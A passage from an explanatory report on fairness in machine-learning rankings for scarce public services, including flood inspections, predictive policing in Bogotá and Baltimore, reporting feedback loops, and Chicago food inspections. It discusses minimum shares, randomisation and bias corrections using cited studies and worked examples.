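| 45% | 49.7% | 42.9% | 1.2 | 58.7% | 43.1% | 1.4 |
| 25% | 32.6% | 21.5% | 1.5 | 37.3% | 23.3% | 1.6 |
| 5% | 9.1% | 3.2% | 2.8 | 8.8% | 4.5% | 2.0 |

The ratio grew with scarcity in both cases, but the cancer data are much stronger evidence. The two groups of patients differed by 0.375 standard deviations. Bell curves with that difference would give a ratio of about 2.1 when the agency serves 5 percent, close to the 2.0 in the table. The Toronto families differed by 0.26 standard deviations, which would give a ratio of about 1.7. The table shows 2.8, but that figure comes from only about 29 families, 16 of them from Inner Toronto, so chance could explain much of the excess.

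To test the effect of accuracy, Moon and colleagues added random noise to the scores. The ratios moved towards one, as they had to, because enough noise turns any ranking into a lottery. A real model can become more accurate in other ways, for example by no longer underestimating one group. In the simulated floods of Agostini and colleagues, letting reporting rates vary made the ranking more accurate, and after Ida the same change brought inspections closer to the population shares. Moon and colleagues' result therefore applies to improvements that reduce noise equally for everyone, and is not a reason for an agency to keep a worse model.

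Scores may also be more accurate for one group than for another. Moon and colleagues expect the gap to widen when the lower-scoring group has the less accurate scores. With averages of 0.8 and 0.3 and a cutoff of 2, the ratio of the groups' selection rates rises from 2.6 to 4.4 if accuracy is 1 for the higher-risk group and 0.2 for the other. If we swap the two accuracies, the agency selects a smaller share of the higher-risk group (3.3 percent) than of the lower-risk group (4.5 percent). The second case is more worrying for floods, because the districts that flood most may also be those whose residents report least.

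### Is the gap unfair if the need is real?

In the cancer data, 10.7 percent of Black patients and 5.5 percent of white patients died of breast cancer within five years, a ratio of 2.0. The ratio of selection rates was the same when there were places for 5 percent of patients. Black patients were 12 percent of the total and would have received about 22 percent of those places, which is 9 points above their population share but roughly in proportion to the deaths. When there were more places, the ratio of selection rates was lower than the ratio of death rates.

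In the simulation, a perfect ranking with places for 5 percent of people selects the 5 percent at highest risk. If those are the people who need help, recall is 100 percent in both groups, even though one group's selection rate is 2.9 times the other's. With an accuracy of 0.2, the ratio falls to 1.2, but the agency reaches only about 11 percent of those people in each group. Moon and colleagues describe imprecision as "an unintentional equity buffer", but it brings the groups' shares closer together by missing most of the people who most need help.

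The objection to the perfect ranking is stronger if many more people need help than the agency can serve. Suppose everyone with a true risk above 1 needs help, which is 42 percent of the higher-risk group and 24 percent of the other. If the agency can serve 5 percent of the population, the perfect ranking selects 18 percent of those in need in the higher-risk group and 11 percent in the other. Recall is therefore unequal, even though everyone selected is at higher risk than everyone left out. We could defend this difference if higher risk means more urgent need, as it often does in an emergency department.

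That defence is weaker for floods, because an inferred probability measures the strength of the evidence, not the water's depth. Suppose 40 of the 100 areas in Hillside flooded, and 40 of the 100 in Riverside. Hillside's many reports let the model divide its areas into 50 with a probability of 0.7 and 50 with a probability of 0.1. The model has so little evidence about Riverside that it gives every area there 0.4. These probabilities are correct on average, and need is equal in both places. If the agency has 50 inspections, it sends them all to Hillside and finds 35 floods, compared with 20 if it had sent them to Riverside. Riverside gets no inspections because they are scarce and the model has less evidence about it.

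### Correct the estimates or require a minimum share

An agency that finds a shortfall can correct its estimates, require a minimum share for the group, or choose some areas at random. A small example shows how these responses differ. The agency can make three inspections among six areas with equal populations, three of which are in disadvantaged districts. The model gives the disadvantaged areas probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the others 0.60, 0.55 and 0.45.

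The expected number of floods found is the sum of the probabilities of the inspected areas. If the agency follows the ranking, it inspects the areas at 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50, and the expected number is 1.65. Only one of the three is disadvantaged. If a rule requires two, the disadvantaged area at 0.30 replaces the one at 0.55, and the expected number falls to 1.40.

Now suppose that residents of the disadvantaged areas report fewer of their floods, and that the first two of these areas have true flood probabilities of 0.65 and 0.58. The original list would then find 1.80 floods on average, and the list with two disadvantaged areas would find 1.83, so the rule raises both the group's share and the number of floods found. It does so whenever the area it adds has a true probability above 0.55, the probability of the area it replaces.

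Correcting the estimates to 0.65 and 0.58 would give the same list without any rule. A correction is better if the agency knows how large the error is, because it adjusts automatically from storm to storm. The minimum share works even if the agency doesn't know how much it underestimates the disadvantaged areas, as long as the model ranks those areas correctly relative to one another. If the suspicion of bias is wrong, either response loses 0.25 finds in this example.

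The theory comes largely from research on hiring. *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2018) analyses the Rooney Rule, which requires employers to interview at least one candidate from an under-represented group. It shows when the rule improves the quality of the people selected if the employer underrates that group. *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2022) describes later work on requiring at least *L* candidates from such a group. When the bias affects only one group, some value of *L* makes the selection nearly as good as it would be without bias.

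Finding that value is harder. In the example, a minimum of three would bring in the last disadvantaged area, and if the true chance of a find there is 0.20, expected finds would drop to 1.43. One way to set the minimum is to use past outcomes. Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, ranked each group separately, looked for the split of the top *k* places that would have given every group equal recall in an earlier period, and then used that split in the next period.

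Suppose that inspectors visited every area after an earlier storm and found four floods in disadvantaged areas and two elsewhere. The top two areas on the model's list of disadvantaged areas had flooded, and so had the top area on its list of other areas. If the agency had inspected only those three areas, it would have found half the floods in each group, a recall of 50 percent. It therefore reserves two of its three inspections for disadvantaged areas next time.

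Lamba and colleagues compared this method with others on four real policy problems. The alternatives included removing the sensitive attribute from the data, resampling the training data and building a fairness constraint into the training. The alternatives' results varied widely from problem to problem, and only separate cutoffs consistently removed the disparities in recall. But the method depends on a trustworthy record of past outcomes. If the record consists of residents' reports, separate cutoffs will equalise recall among reported floods and carry the under-reporting into decisions about the next storm.

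### Choosing partly at random

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue for giving more people a chance at a scarce resource. They draw on the philosopher John Broome, who held that a person can have a claim to a good even if someone else's claim is slightly stronger. If two patients with equal claims need the same kidney, fairness calls for a lottery. Broome argued that it would be strange for a patient with a slightly weaker claim to have no chance at all. A lottery weighted by the strength of the claims would give both patients a chance.

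The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that such a lottery could give a medicine to someone who would otherwise lose a finger rather than to someone who would otherwise die. Jain and colleagues accept the point and propose randomising only near the cutoff, where the claims are close. Their second argument, which doesn't depend on Broome, is that estimates are uncertain, and an agency that always follows the ranking treats tiny differences as known facts. If several agencies rank people in similar ways, or one agency does so repeatedly, the same people can lose every time.

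This kind of randomisation can reduce accuracy only slightly. Jain and colleagues used Swiss records from 2003 to select a quarter of unemployed people for help, aiming to choose those who would stay out of work for at least a year. About 44 percent of all the people in the records stayed out of work that long, compared with 63.3 percent of those with the highest scores, averaged over three types of model. The researchers then gave half the places to the top scorers and filled the other half by lottery from the people nearest the cutoff. The share of selected people who stayed out of work for at least a year fell by only 0.8 percent. In a separate simulation with at least three decision-makers, when randomisation lowered expected success by 2 percent, there were more than 20 percent fewer people whom every decision-maker rejected.

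But a lottery near the cutoff can also reduce the disadvantaged group's share. Suppose the agency in the six-area example inspects the areas at 0.60 and 0.55, then draws the third from those at 0.50, 0.45 and 0.30, with each area's chance proportional to its probability. The third inspection goes to a disadvantaged area 64 percent of the time, whereas under the strict ranking it always did. The table compares the options.

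| How the agency chooses | Disadvantaged areas inspected, on average | Expected finds if the estimates are right | Expected finds if two areas stand at 0.65 and 0.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest estimates | 1 | 1.65 | 1.80 |
| At least two disadvantaged areas | 2 | 1.40 | 1.83 |
| Top two, then a weighted draw | 0.64 | 1.58 | 1.71 |
| Equal lottery among all six | 1.5 | 1.30 | 1.52 |

The equal lottery puts half of its inspections in disadvantaged areas, matching their share of the population, but finds the fewest floods in both cases. The minimum-share rule finds more floods and also reaches more of the disadvantaged areas. A minimum is the more direct way to raise a group's share. With randomisation, however, an area that falls just below the cutoff in every storm would eventually get a visit, and the agency would learn whether its estimate was right.

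Jain and colleagues also propose a lottery that reflects how uncertain each person's place on the list is. They trained 11 versions of a model on different halves of the data, gave places to everyone all 11 versions selected, and filled the remaining places by lottery, with each person's chances based on how many versions had selected them. With one type of model, this randomised 32 percent of the places and lowered the success rate from 64.3 to 64.1 percent. A flood agency with 1,000 draws of its ranking could do something similar by picking one draw at random and inspecting its top-ranked areas. In the four-area city, using the draws given earlier, Kingsmead would have an 80 percent chance of a visit, Dockside 70 percent and Millbrook 50 percent.

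### The cost of equity in New York's tree inspections

The six-area example uses made-up numbers, but Liu and Garg estimated the trade-off between equal service and overall performance from New York's records. They simulated how the parks department could have handled 75,076 street-tree inspection requests in 2019 with the number of inspections it actually made each day. The policies varied how the city divided inspections among the five boroughs and how each borough ranked six categories of request, such as hazards and pruning.

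For each category and borough, the cost of a request was

cost = priority × (fraction inspected × median delay in days + fraction not inspected × 100)

so a request that never led to an inspection counted as a delay of 100 days. A policy's efficiency loss is the total cost of all requests. Its equity loss is the difference in cost between the worst and best boroughs, added up over the categories. The table gives both as a fraction of the loss under the city's past practice, so lower is better and anything below one is an improvement. Liu and Garg chose the policies using data from 2019 and then tested them on later years.

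| Policy | Efficiency loss, 2019 | Equity loss, 2019 | Efficiency loss, 2022 | Equity loss, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most efficient | 0.800 | 0.825 | 0.660 | 0.621 |
| Most equitable | 0.902 | 0.426 | 0.718 | 0.532 |
| Balanced | 0.808 | 0.447 | 0.665 | 0.495 |

In 2019, the most equitable policy was 12.8 percent less efficient than the most efficient one and reduced the equity loss by 48.3 percent. The balanced policy reduced it by almost as much and was only 1 percent less efficient. All three policies did better than the city's past practice on both measures, in 2019 and in the later years. Liu and Garg explain that long delays in one borough lower both efficiency and equity, so shortening them improves both.

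Much of the improvement came from changing which requests got an inspection. The balanced policy inspected at least 95 percent of hazards in every borough, up from between 70 and 86 percent. But it inspected only 10 percent of pruning requests in the Bronx, down from 85 percent, so residents waiting for pruning might not see an improvement. The result also depends on the priority given to each category, which the researchers set with advice from the department. With equal priorities, all three policies would have been 2 or 3 percent less efficient than past practice, though still more equitable.

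Here too, scarcity increases the efficiency lost by making inspections more equitable. Liu and Garg show in a simplified mathematical model that this trade-off is largest when boroughs have different kinds of problems and the city has little spare capacity. Increasing the number of inspections by a quarter in the simulation made the trade-off substantially smaller. Letting inspectors work across borough lines improved efficiency by about 5 percent, less than the difference between the most efficient and most equitable policies.

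The department has not adopted any of these policies, so nobody has observed their effects. The equity measure compares whole boroughs, each of which has rich and poor neighbourhoods, so a policy could equalise the boroughs and still leave poorer residents with longer waits. Because the costs are attached to requests, a dangerous tree that nobody reports adds nothing to the total, and a neighbourhood where people rarely call would appear to have low costs.

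## Does unequal reporting also shift policing and food inspections?

In simulations, software that predicts crime from residents' reports sends fewer patrols than the amount of crime would justify to districts where residents report a smaller share of crimes. Chicago's food inspections have a similar problem, but the unequal records come from the inspectors, some of whom cited restaurants much more often than others. Whether people want the visit also matters more in both cases than it does for blocked drains.

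### Crime hot spots in Bogotá

Predictive policing uses past crime records to predict where crime will happen next, so that police can patrol those places. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) simulates it with survey data from Bogotá, Colombia. The city's chamber of commerce asked about 10,000 residents whether they had been victims of a crime in the first half of 2014, and whether they had reported it. Across 19 districts, the share of respondents who had been victims ranged from 5 to 18 percent, and the share of victims who had reported the crime to the police ranged from 13 to 33 percent.

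The survey gave rates only for whole districts, so the researchers simulated individual crimes. They generated six years of crimes in clusters, with each crime making others nearby more likely for a while. For the set of true crimes, they kept enough in each district to match its victimisation rate and its population (divided by 40 to save computing time). They then created the reported crimes by keeping each true crime with a probability equal to its district's reporting rate, which was about 13% in Usaquén and 28% in Kennedy.

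They then trained one model on all the crimes and another on the reported ones. Both were similar to PredPol, a commercial program that several American police departments have used. On each of 189 days, each model picked the 50 one-kilometre squares with the most predicted crime, about 6 percent of the city. The researchers repeated the simulation 50 times.

The model trained on all crimes picked about the right number of squares in every district. The model trained on reported crimes picked, on average, 20.4 percent of the correct number in Usaquén and 126.1 percent in Kennedy. The table shows four districts, with shares calculated from the survey rates and district populations. The last column gives the average minimum level of true crime at which the model trained on reported crimes picked a square, measured in expected crimes per day in the scaled-down city.

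| District | Reporting rate | Share of residents | Share of crimes | Share of reported crimes | Minimum true crime in a selected square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 13% | 6.2% | 10.0% | 5.9% | 0.62 |
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 15% | 4.7% | 5.0% | 3.4% | 0.73 |
| Kennedy | 28% | 13.5% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 0.27 |
| Puente Aranda | 32% | 3.2% | 4.0% | 5.8% | 0.32 |

A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before the model would pick it. Usaquén's share of the reports was a little over half its share of the crimes, yet it lost four-fifths of its hot spots. Selecting only the top 50 squares magnifies the error, because a square just below the cutoff gets no patrol.

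In all four districts, the share of residents is closer to the share of crimes than the share of reports is. That supports using population as a check on biased records, but the pattern doesn't hold everywhere. The district of Suba has 15 percent of the residents, 7 percent of the crimes and 6 percent of the reports. An auditor who compared patrols with population there would see a large shortfall, most of it due to a real difference in crime.

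Akpinar and colleagues also tried dividing each prediction by the district's reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots in most districts closer to the truth, but the model still often picked the wrong squares. The correction multiplies every prediction in a district by the same factor, so it can't identify the squares where the most crimes went unrecorded. An audit of district shares would miss this error. The correction would be harder in practice because victim surveys usually record where people live rather than where the crime took place.

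The errors did not consistently favour richer or poorer districts. Usaquén, one of the wealthiest, and Ciudad Bolívar, home to some of the poorest residents, both had below-average reporting rates. The districts with too many predicted hot spots were mostly middle or working class. An auditor in the United States also cannot assume that Black victims report less. Akpinar and colleagues cite Xie and Lauritsen (2012), who found that victims reported 44 percent of assaults in which both people were Black, compared with 25 to 33 percent for other racial pairings.

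Newer models are designed to learn reporting rates during training. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction* (Wu and Frias-Martinez, 2024) tests this approach in four American cities, using characteristics such as poverty and unemployment to estimate how much crime goes unreported. The predictions became fairer between racial and ethnic groups but less accurate. The city data contained only recorded crimes, so some of the lost accuracy may come from correctly predicting crimes that nobody reported.

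### When inspections create the next records

In the Bogotá simulation, where the police went did not affect crimes or reports. But real inspections add to the records that influence where inspectors go next.

Suppose a city inspects Hillside and Riverside for rats, and a visit to either has a 20 percent chance of finding them. For historical reasons, the city has 60 records of rats in Hillside and 40 in Riverside, and it divides its next 100 visits in the same proportion. Inspectors find rats on 12 of the 60 visits to Hillside and 8 of the 40 to Riverside. The records now total 72 and 48, which is still 60 percent to 40, so the city divides the next 100 visits as before and never learns that the two areas are equally infested.

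Ranking makes the problem worse. If the city sends all 100 visits to the area with more records, the totals become 80 for Hillside and 40 for Riverside. Hillside's lead grows even though it has no more rats than Riverside, and no inspector will visit Riverside again.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) worked out the long-run result of the proportional version by treating the records as coloured balls in an urn. The colour of the ball drawn determines which of two areas an officer visits, and finding a crime there adds another ball of that colour. If the areas have equal crime rates, the final division of visits depends on the starting records and early luck. With one record each at the start, every possible division is equally likely. If the rates are 10 and 11 percent, the second area eventually gets all the visits, although it has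 only 52 percent of the crime.

That could take a very long time. When the two areas start with equal records, the second gets two-thirds of the visits only after the first area's records have grown about a thousandfold. Discarding old records, as PredPol does, speeds this up. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland districts using estimates of drug use, and removed about 1 percent of the records each day. Over 1,000 days, the simulation moved towards sending every officer to one district, which should have received 56.7 percent of them.

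Reports from residents can weaken the loop because they arrive whether or not an inspector visits. The table applies Ensign and colleagues' formula to Hillside and Riverside, giving inspection records and residents' reports equal weight. "Accurate" reports are proportional to the problems in each area. In the last row, residents report 80 percent of problems in Hillside and 30 percent in Riverside.

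| Problem rate, Hillside | Problem rate, Riverside | Records used | Riverside's share of problems | Riverside's eventual share of visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | Inspections only | 52% | 100% |
| 10% | 11% | Inspections and accurate reports | 52% | 54% |
| 10% | 30% | Inspections and accurate reports | 75% | 82% |
| 20% | 20% | Inspections and unequal reports | 50% | 27% |

Accurate reports remove nearly all of the distortion when the areas are similar, but leave more of it when the areas differ. Unequal reports create another distortion. Riverside gets 27 percent of the visits, exactly its share of the reports, and the inspections don't correct this because inspectors find most problems where they go most often.

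Reports can also depend on earlier visits. Akpinar and colleagues cite Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2016), who found that residents of Milwaukee's Black neighbourhoods became far less likely to report crime after news of police violence against an unarmed Black man. Where visits discourage people from calling, they change the reports that help direct later visits.

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some inspection records before the model uses them. If 60 percent of visits go to Hillside, the city ignores 60 percent of the finds there and 40 percent of those in Riverside. In the rat example, that leaves an average of 4.8 finds from each area, which correctly shows that the two areas are equally infested. Comparing finds per visit would give the same answer. Neither method works for an area that gets no visits, which is another reason to inspect some areas at random. The researchers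 also warn that their correction may fail if residents' reports are inaccurate.

*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reinforcing loops, which push a system further from its starting point, from balancing loops, which steady it. In a balancing loop, inspectors get rid of the rats they find, so Hillside produces fewer records next time and loses some of its visits. That is sensible if the rats are gone for good. But if patrols are keeping crime down, moving them because recorded crime has fallen could bring the crime back. An auditor therefore needs a sign of trouble other than a changing share of visits. *Beyond Ads* (2021) suggests looking for a facility that is inspected at the expense of another that pollutes more often.

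### Two policing methods in Baltimore

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared predictive policing with hot spot policing, an older method that sends officers wherever past crimes are densest. The study used PredPol's method for predictive policing and two crime-density maps for hot spot policing, one drawn from the past month of records and one from about a year. The simulation covered 300 days from January 1, 2019, using Baltimore's crime records.

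Each day, the method under test assigned officers to neighbourhoods. One officer had a 50 percent chance of detecting a crime, two officers had a 75 percent chance, and crimes in neighbourhoods without officers went undetected. The detected crimes joined the records used for the next day's assignments. The researchers tested all eight combinations of 40 or 400 officers, with or without residents' reports, and all crimes or only aggravated assaults.

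They measured racial fairness in two ways. The first compared the average share of officers sent to a Black neighbourhood with the average sent to a white one. The second divided each neighbourhood's share of officers by its share of crime before averaging. Neither measure accounts for a neighbourhood's population. If a Black neighbourhood of 8,000 people and a white one of 2,000 each get 1 percent of the officers, the first measure shows no difference, although the white neighbourhood has four times as many officers per resident.

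Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol had the smallest racial gap in five of the eight settings by the first measure and six by the second, and it detected the largest fraction of crimes in seven. But inequality between individual neighbourhoods grew over time in all eight settings under PredPol, compared with six under the one-month map and three under the one-year map. PredPol's inequality also grew fastest by most measures, although the one-month map usually had the fastest-growing racial gap in officers per neighbourhood. By the last day, the one-year map detected the most crimes in six settings. PredPol might lose its advantage in a longer run, but the researchers stopped at 300 days because changes in real crime would have been hard to separate from the feedback after that.

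The direction of the bias depended on the crimes in the data. PredPol increasingly sent officers to Black neighbourhoods when it used data on aggravated assaults, but in most settings it shifted them towards white neighbourhoods when it used data on all crimes. With all-crime data, the neighbourhoods it most often over-policed relative to their crime were mainly white, including Mount Vernon and Canton. It often over-policed Sandtown-Winchester, a Black neighbourhood, with either kind of data. In an earlier simulation of drug policing in Oakland by Lum and Isaac (2016), by contrast, feedback repeatedly sent police to minority and low-income neighbourhoods.

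In some settings the racial gap shrank because the method at first favoured one group's neighbourhoods and then shifted towards the other's. If the shift continued, the gap would reach zero and then reopen in the other direction. An audit on the day the gap crossed zero would find equal treatment, so an auditor should track it over time.

Where the simulation included residents' reports, every crime had a 40 percent chance of being reported, regardless of neighbourhood. The researchers based this figure on national reporting rates for different crimes. The simulation therefore leaves out the differences in reporting rates between neighbourhoods that caused the errors in Bogotá. It also treats Baltimore's recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened, so places where people seldom call the police look safer than they are, even in the "true" crime figures used to judge fairness.

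### Strict and lenient food inspectors in Chicago

Complaints are an uneven guide to problems. In a Chinese data set cited in *Automated Call for Action* (Jurkevicius and Hsu, 2026), the number of environmental complaints varied with income and internet access. In 2015 the Chicago Department of Public Health began using a model to help decide the order of routine inspections at more than 15,000 restaurants and other food businesses. It avoided part of this problem by training the model only on routine inspections, leaving out those prompted by complaints. But *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) found that the records still depended heavily on who did the inspecting.

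The model estimates the chance that an inspector will cite a critical violation, an immediate health hazard such as food at an unsafe temperature. To protect inspectors' identities, the city put those with similar effects on the model's predictions together, forming six groups named after colours. Inspectors in the purple group cited a critical violation on 40.6 percent of visits, and those in the brown group on 2.4 percent. If an inspector from the purple group had made the last visit, the model multiplied a restaurant's odds of a violation by 4.7. A critical or serious violation at that visit raised the odds by only about a third to a half.

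The city tested the model on 1,637 inspections from September and October 2014. The model ranked all 99 businesses last seen by purple inspectors in the first 234 places, where a random order would have put about 14 of them. (Kannan and colleagues describe the group as the previous inspector's, but a later analysis describes it as the group of the inspector making the visit.) Inspectors cited 43 of the 99 for critical violations, about three times the usual rate, so the model predicted citations well.

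The 99 businesses weren't necessarily more dangerous. *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (Singh, Shah and colleagues, 2021) examined restaurants that more than one group of inspectors had visited. Purple inspectors cited critical violations on 40.2 percent of their visits and brown inspectors on 2.5 percent, almost the same as their overall rates. This is good evidence that the difference comes mainly from the inspectors. A low rate doesn't necessarily mean careless work, because some inspectors may help owners fix a problem on the spot instead of citing them.

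Inspectors work in particular parts of the city, so their habits affected which residents benefited from early inspections. The purple group made about 98 percent of its inspections in the centre, north and far north, and none in the southwest or northwest. Singh and colleagues reordered past inspections by the model's scores over 16 periods of 60 days. Under the city's actual schedule, inspectors found critical violations at about the same time in every part of Chicago. Under the model's schedule, they would have found them later than average in five of the nine regions, including two where the delay was at least 10 days.

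Inspectors eventually visit every restaurant, so an auditor has to look at the order of visits instead of the total, for example by calculating who lives near the first half of the restaurants on the list. Kannan and colleagues point out that visiting every restaurant also limits feedback, since no restaurant disappears from the records. But an inspector who notices that a restaurant comes early on the list may expect violations and judge it more strictly.

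Singh and colleagues found only small differences by race and income. They assigned each restaurant's inspection time to the residents of the surrounding census block group, a unit smaller than a tract, in proportion to their numbers. The model's schedule slightly favoured areas with many white or Black residents over mainly Hispanic ones, and higher-income people over lower-income people. The researchers call both analyses "essentially a null result".

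They also doubt that their measure could detect unfairness. Chicago is highly segregated, so they had expected the differences between regions to produce differences between racial groups. The method assumes that residents benefit equally from the restaurants near their homes, but many customers live elsewhere, particularly downtown. The lack of a clear racial gap is therefore weak evidence that the schedule was fair, and the evidence of unequal delays between regions is much stronger.

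Removing the inspector groups and retraining the model reduced the differences between groups but did not clearly help the regions, probably because other features were correlated with the groups. Singh and colleagues also tried a simpler change, ranking each inspector group's restaurants separately, and it almost eliminated the differences between groups. Suppose a strict inspector has three restaurants with scores of 60, 40 and 20 percent, and a lenient one has three with scores of 5, 3 and 1 percent. A single ranking puts all the strict inspector's restaurants first, while separate rankings put the restaurants at 60 and 5 percent first.

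In theory, a single ranking finds violations faster than separate rankings. But some of that advantage may be unachievable, because a single ranking would give strict inspectors most of the early work and leave the others waiting.

### When a visit is a burden

Kannan and colleagues thought the Chicago model was unfair to restaurants, which face an earlier inspection because of an inspector they did not choose. Singh and colleagues treated the same early inspection as a benefit to people living nearby. Both views can be right, so an auditor should calculate separate shares for owners and residents, and expect them to support different conclusions about fairness.

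Who loses from unequal reporting also depends on whether visits help or burden residents. If patrols in Bogotá mainly prevent crime, the model's errors harm Usaquén, which gets too few, and a served share below the reference share is a reason for concern. If patrols mainly lead to stops and fines, the errors harm Kennedy, which gets too many, and a served share above the reference share is a reason for concern.

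When visits burden the people visited, the auditor should measure not only recall but also the fraction of people without the problem who get a visit anyway. If inspectors visit 30 percent of law-abiding businesses in one group's areas and 10 percent elsewhere, law-abiding businesses in that group's areas bear three times the burden on average, even if every fine is deserved.

Many visits bring both help and harm. Suppose a disadvantaged group makes up 54 percent of a city and gets 54 of every 100 patrols. Each patrol prevents the same amount of crime wherever it goes, but officers stop an average of three innocent people per patrol in the group's areas and one elsewhere. The group gets 54 percent of the protection and 78 percent of the stops (162 of 208). The share gap is zero for patrols and 24 points for stops.

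The balance between the benefits and harms of patrols varies between places. Akpinar and colleagues cite a trial in Pittsburgh that reported a 34 percent drop in serious violent crime in temporary hot spots and only four arrests during 20,000 patrols. That suggests a large benefit with little harm, although arrest counts leave out stops and searches, and a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence that crime fell. In Baltimore, people protested in 2015 after Freddie Gray died from injuries suffered in police custody. The protests were partly about heavy surveillance and wrongful arrests in Black neighbourhoods, but also about slow responses when residents there called for help, so a single figure for the share of police sent there could not represent both complaints.

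Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, asked 30 British police officers, community representatives and academics to assess uses of AI in policing. All three discussion groups that rated hot spot prediction called it a medium risk, suitable only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks. Throughout the workshop, participants repeatedly discussed whether a tool worked, whether it brought a real benefit, and whether everyone would share that benefit.

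An agency should ask the same questions before it corrects for under-reporting. Some residents may not call because they don't know the number or expect no response, and a correction would send them help they want. But it would also send more visits to any residents who don't call because they fear what a visit will bring.
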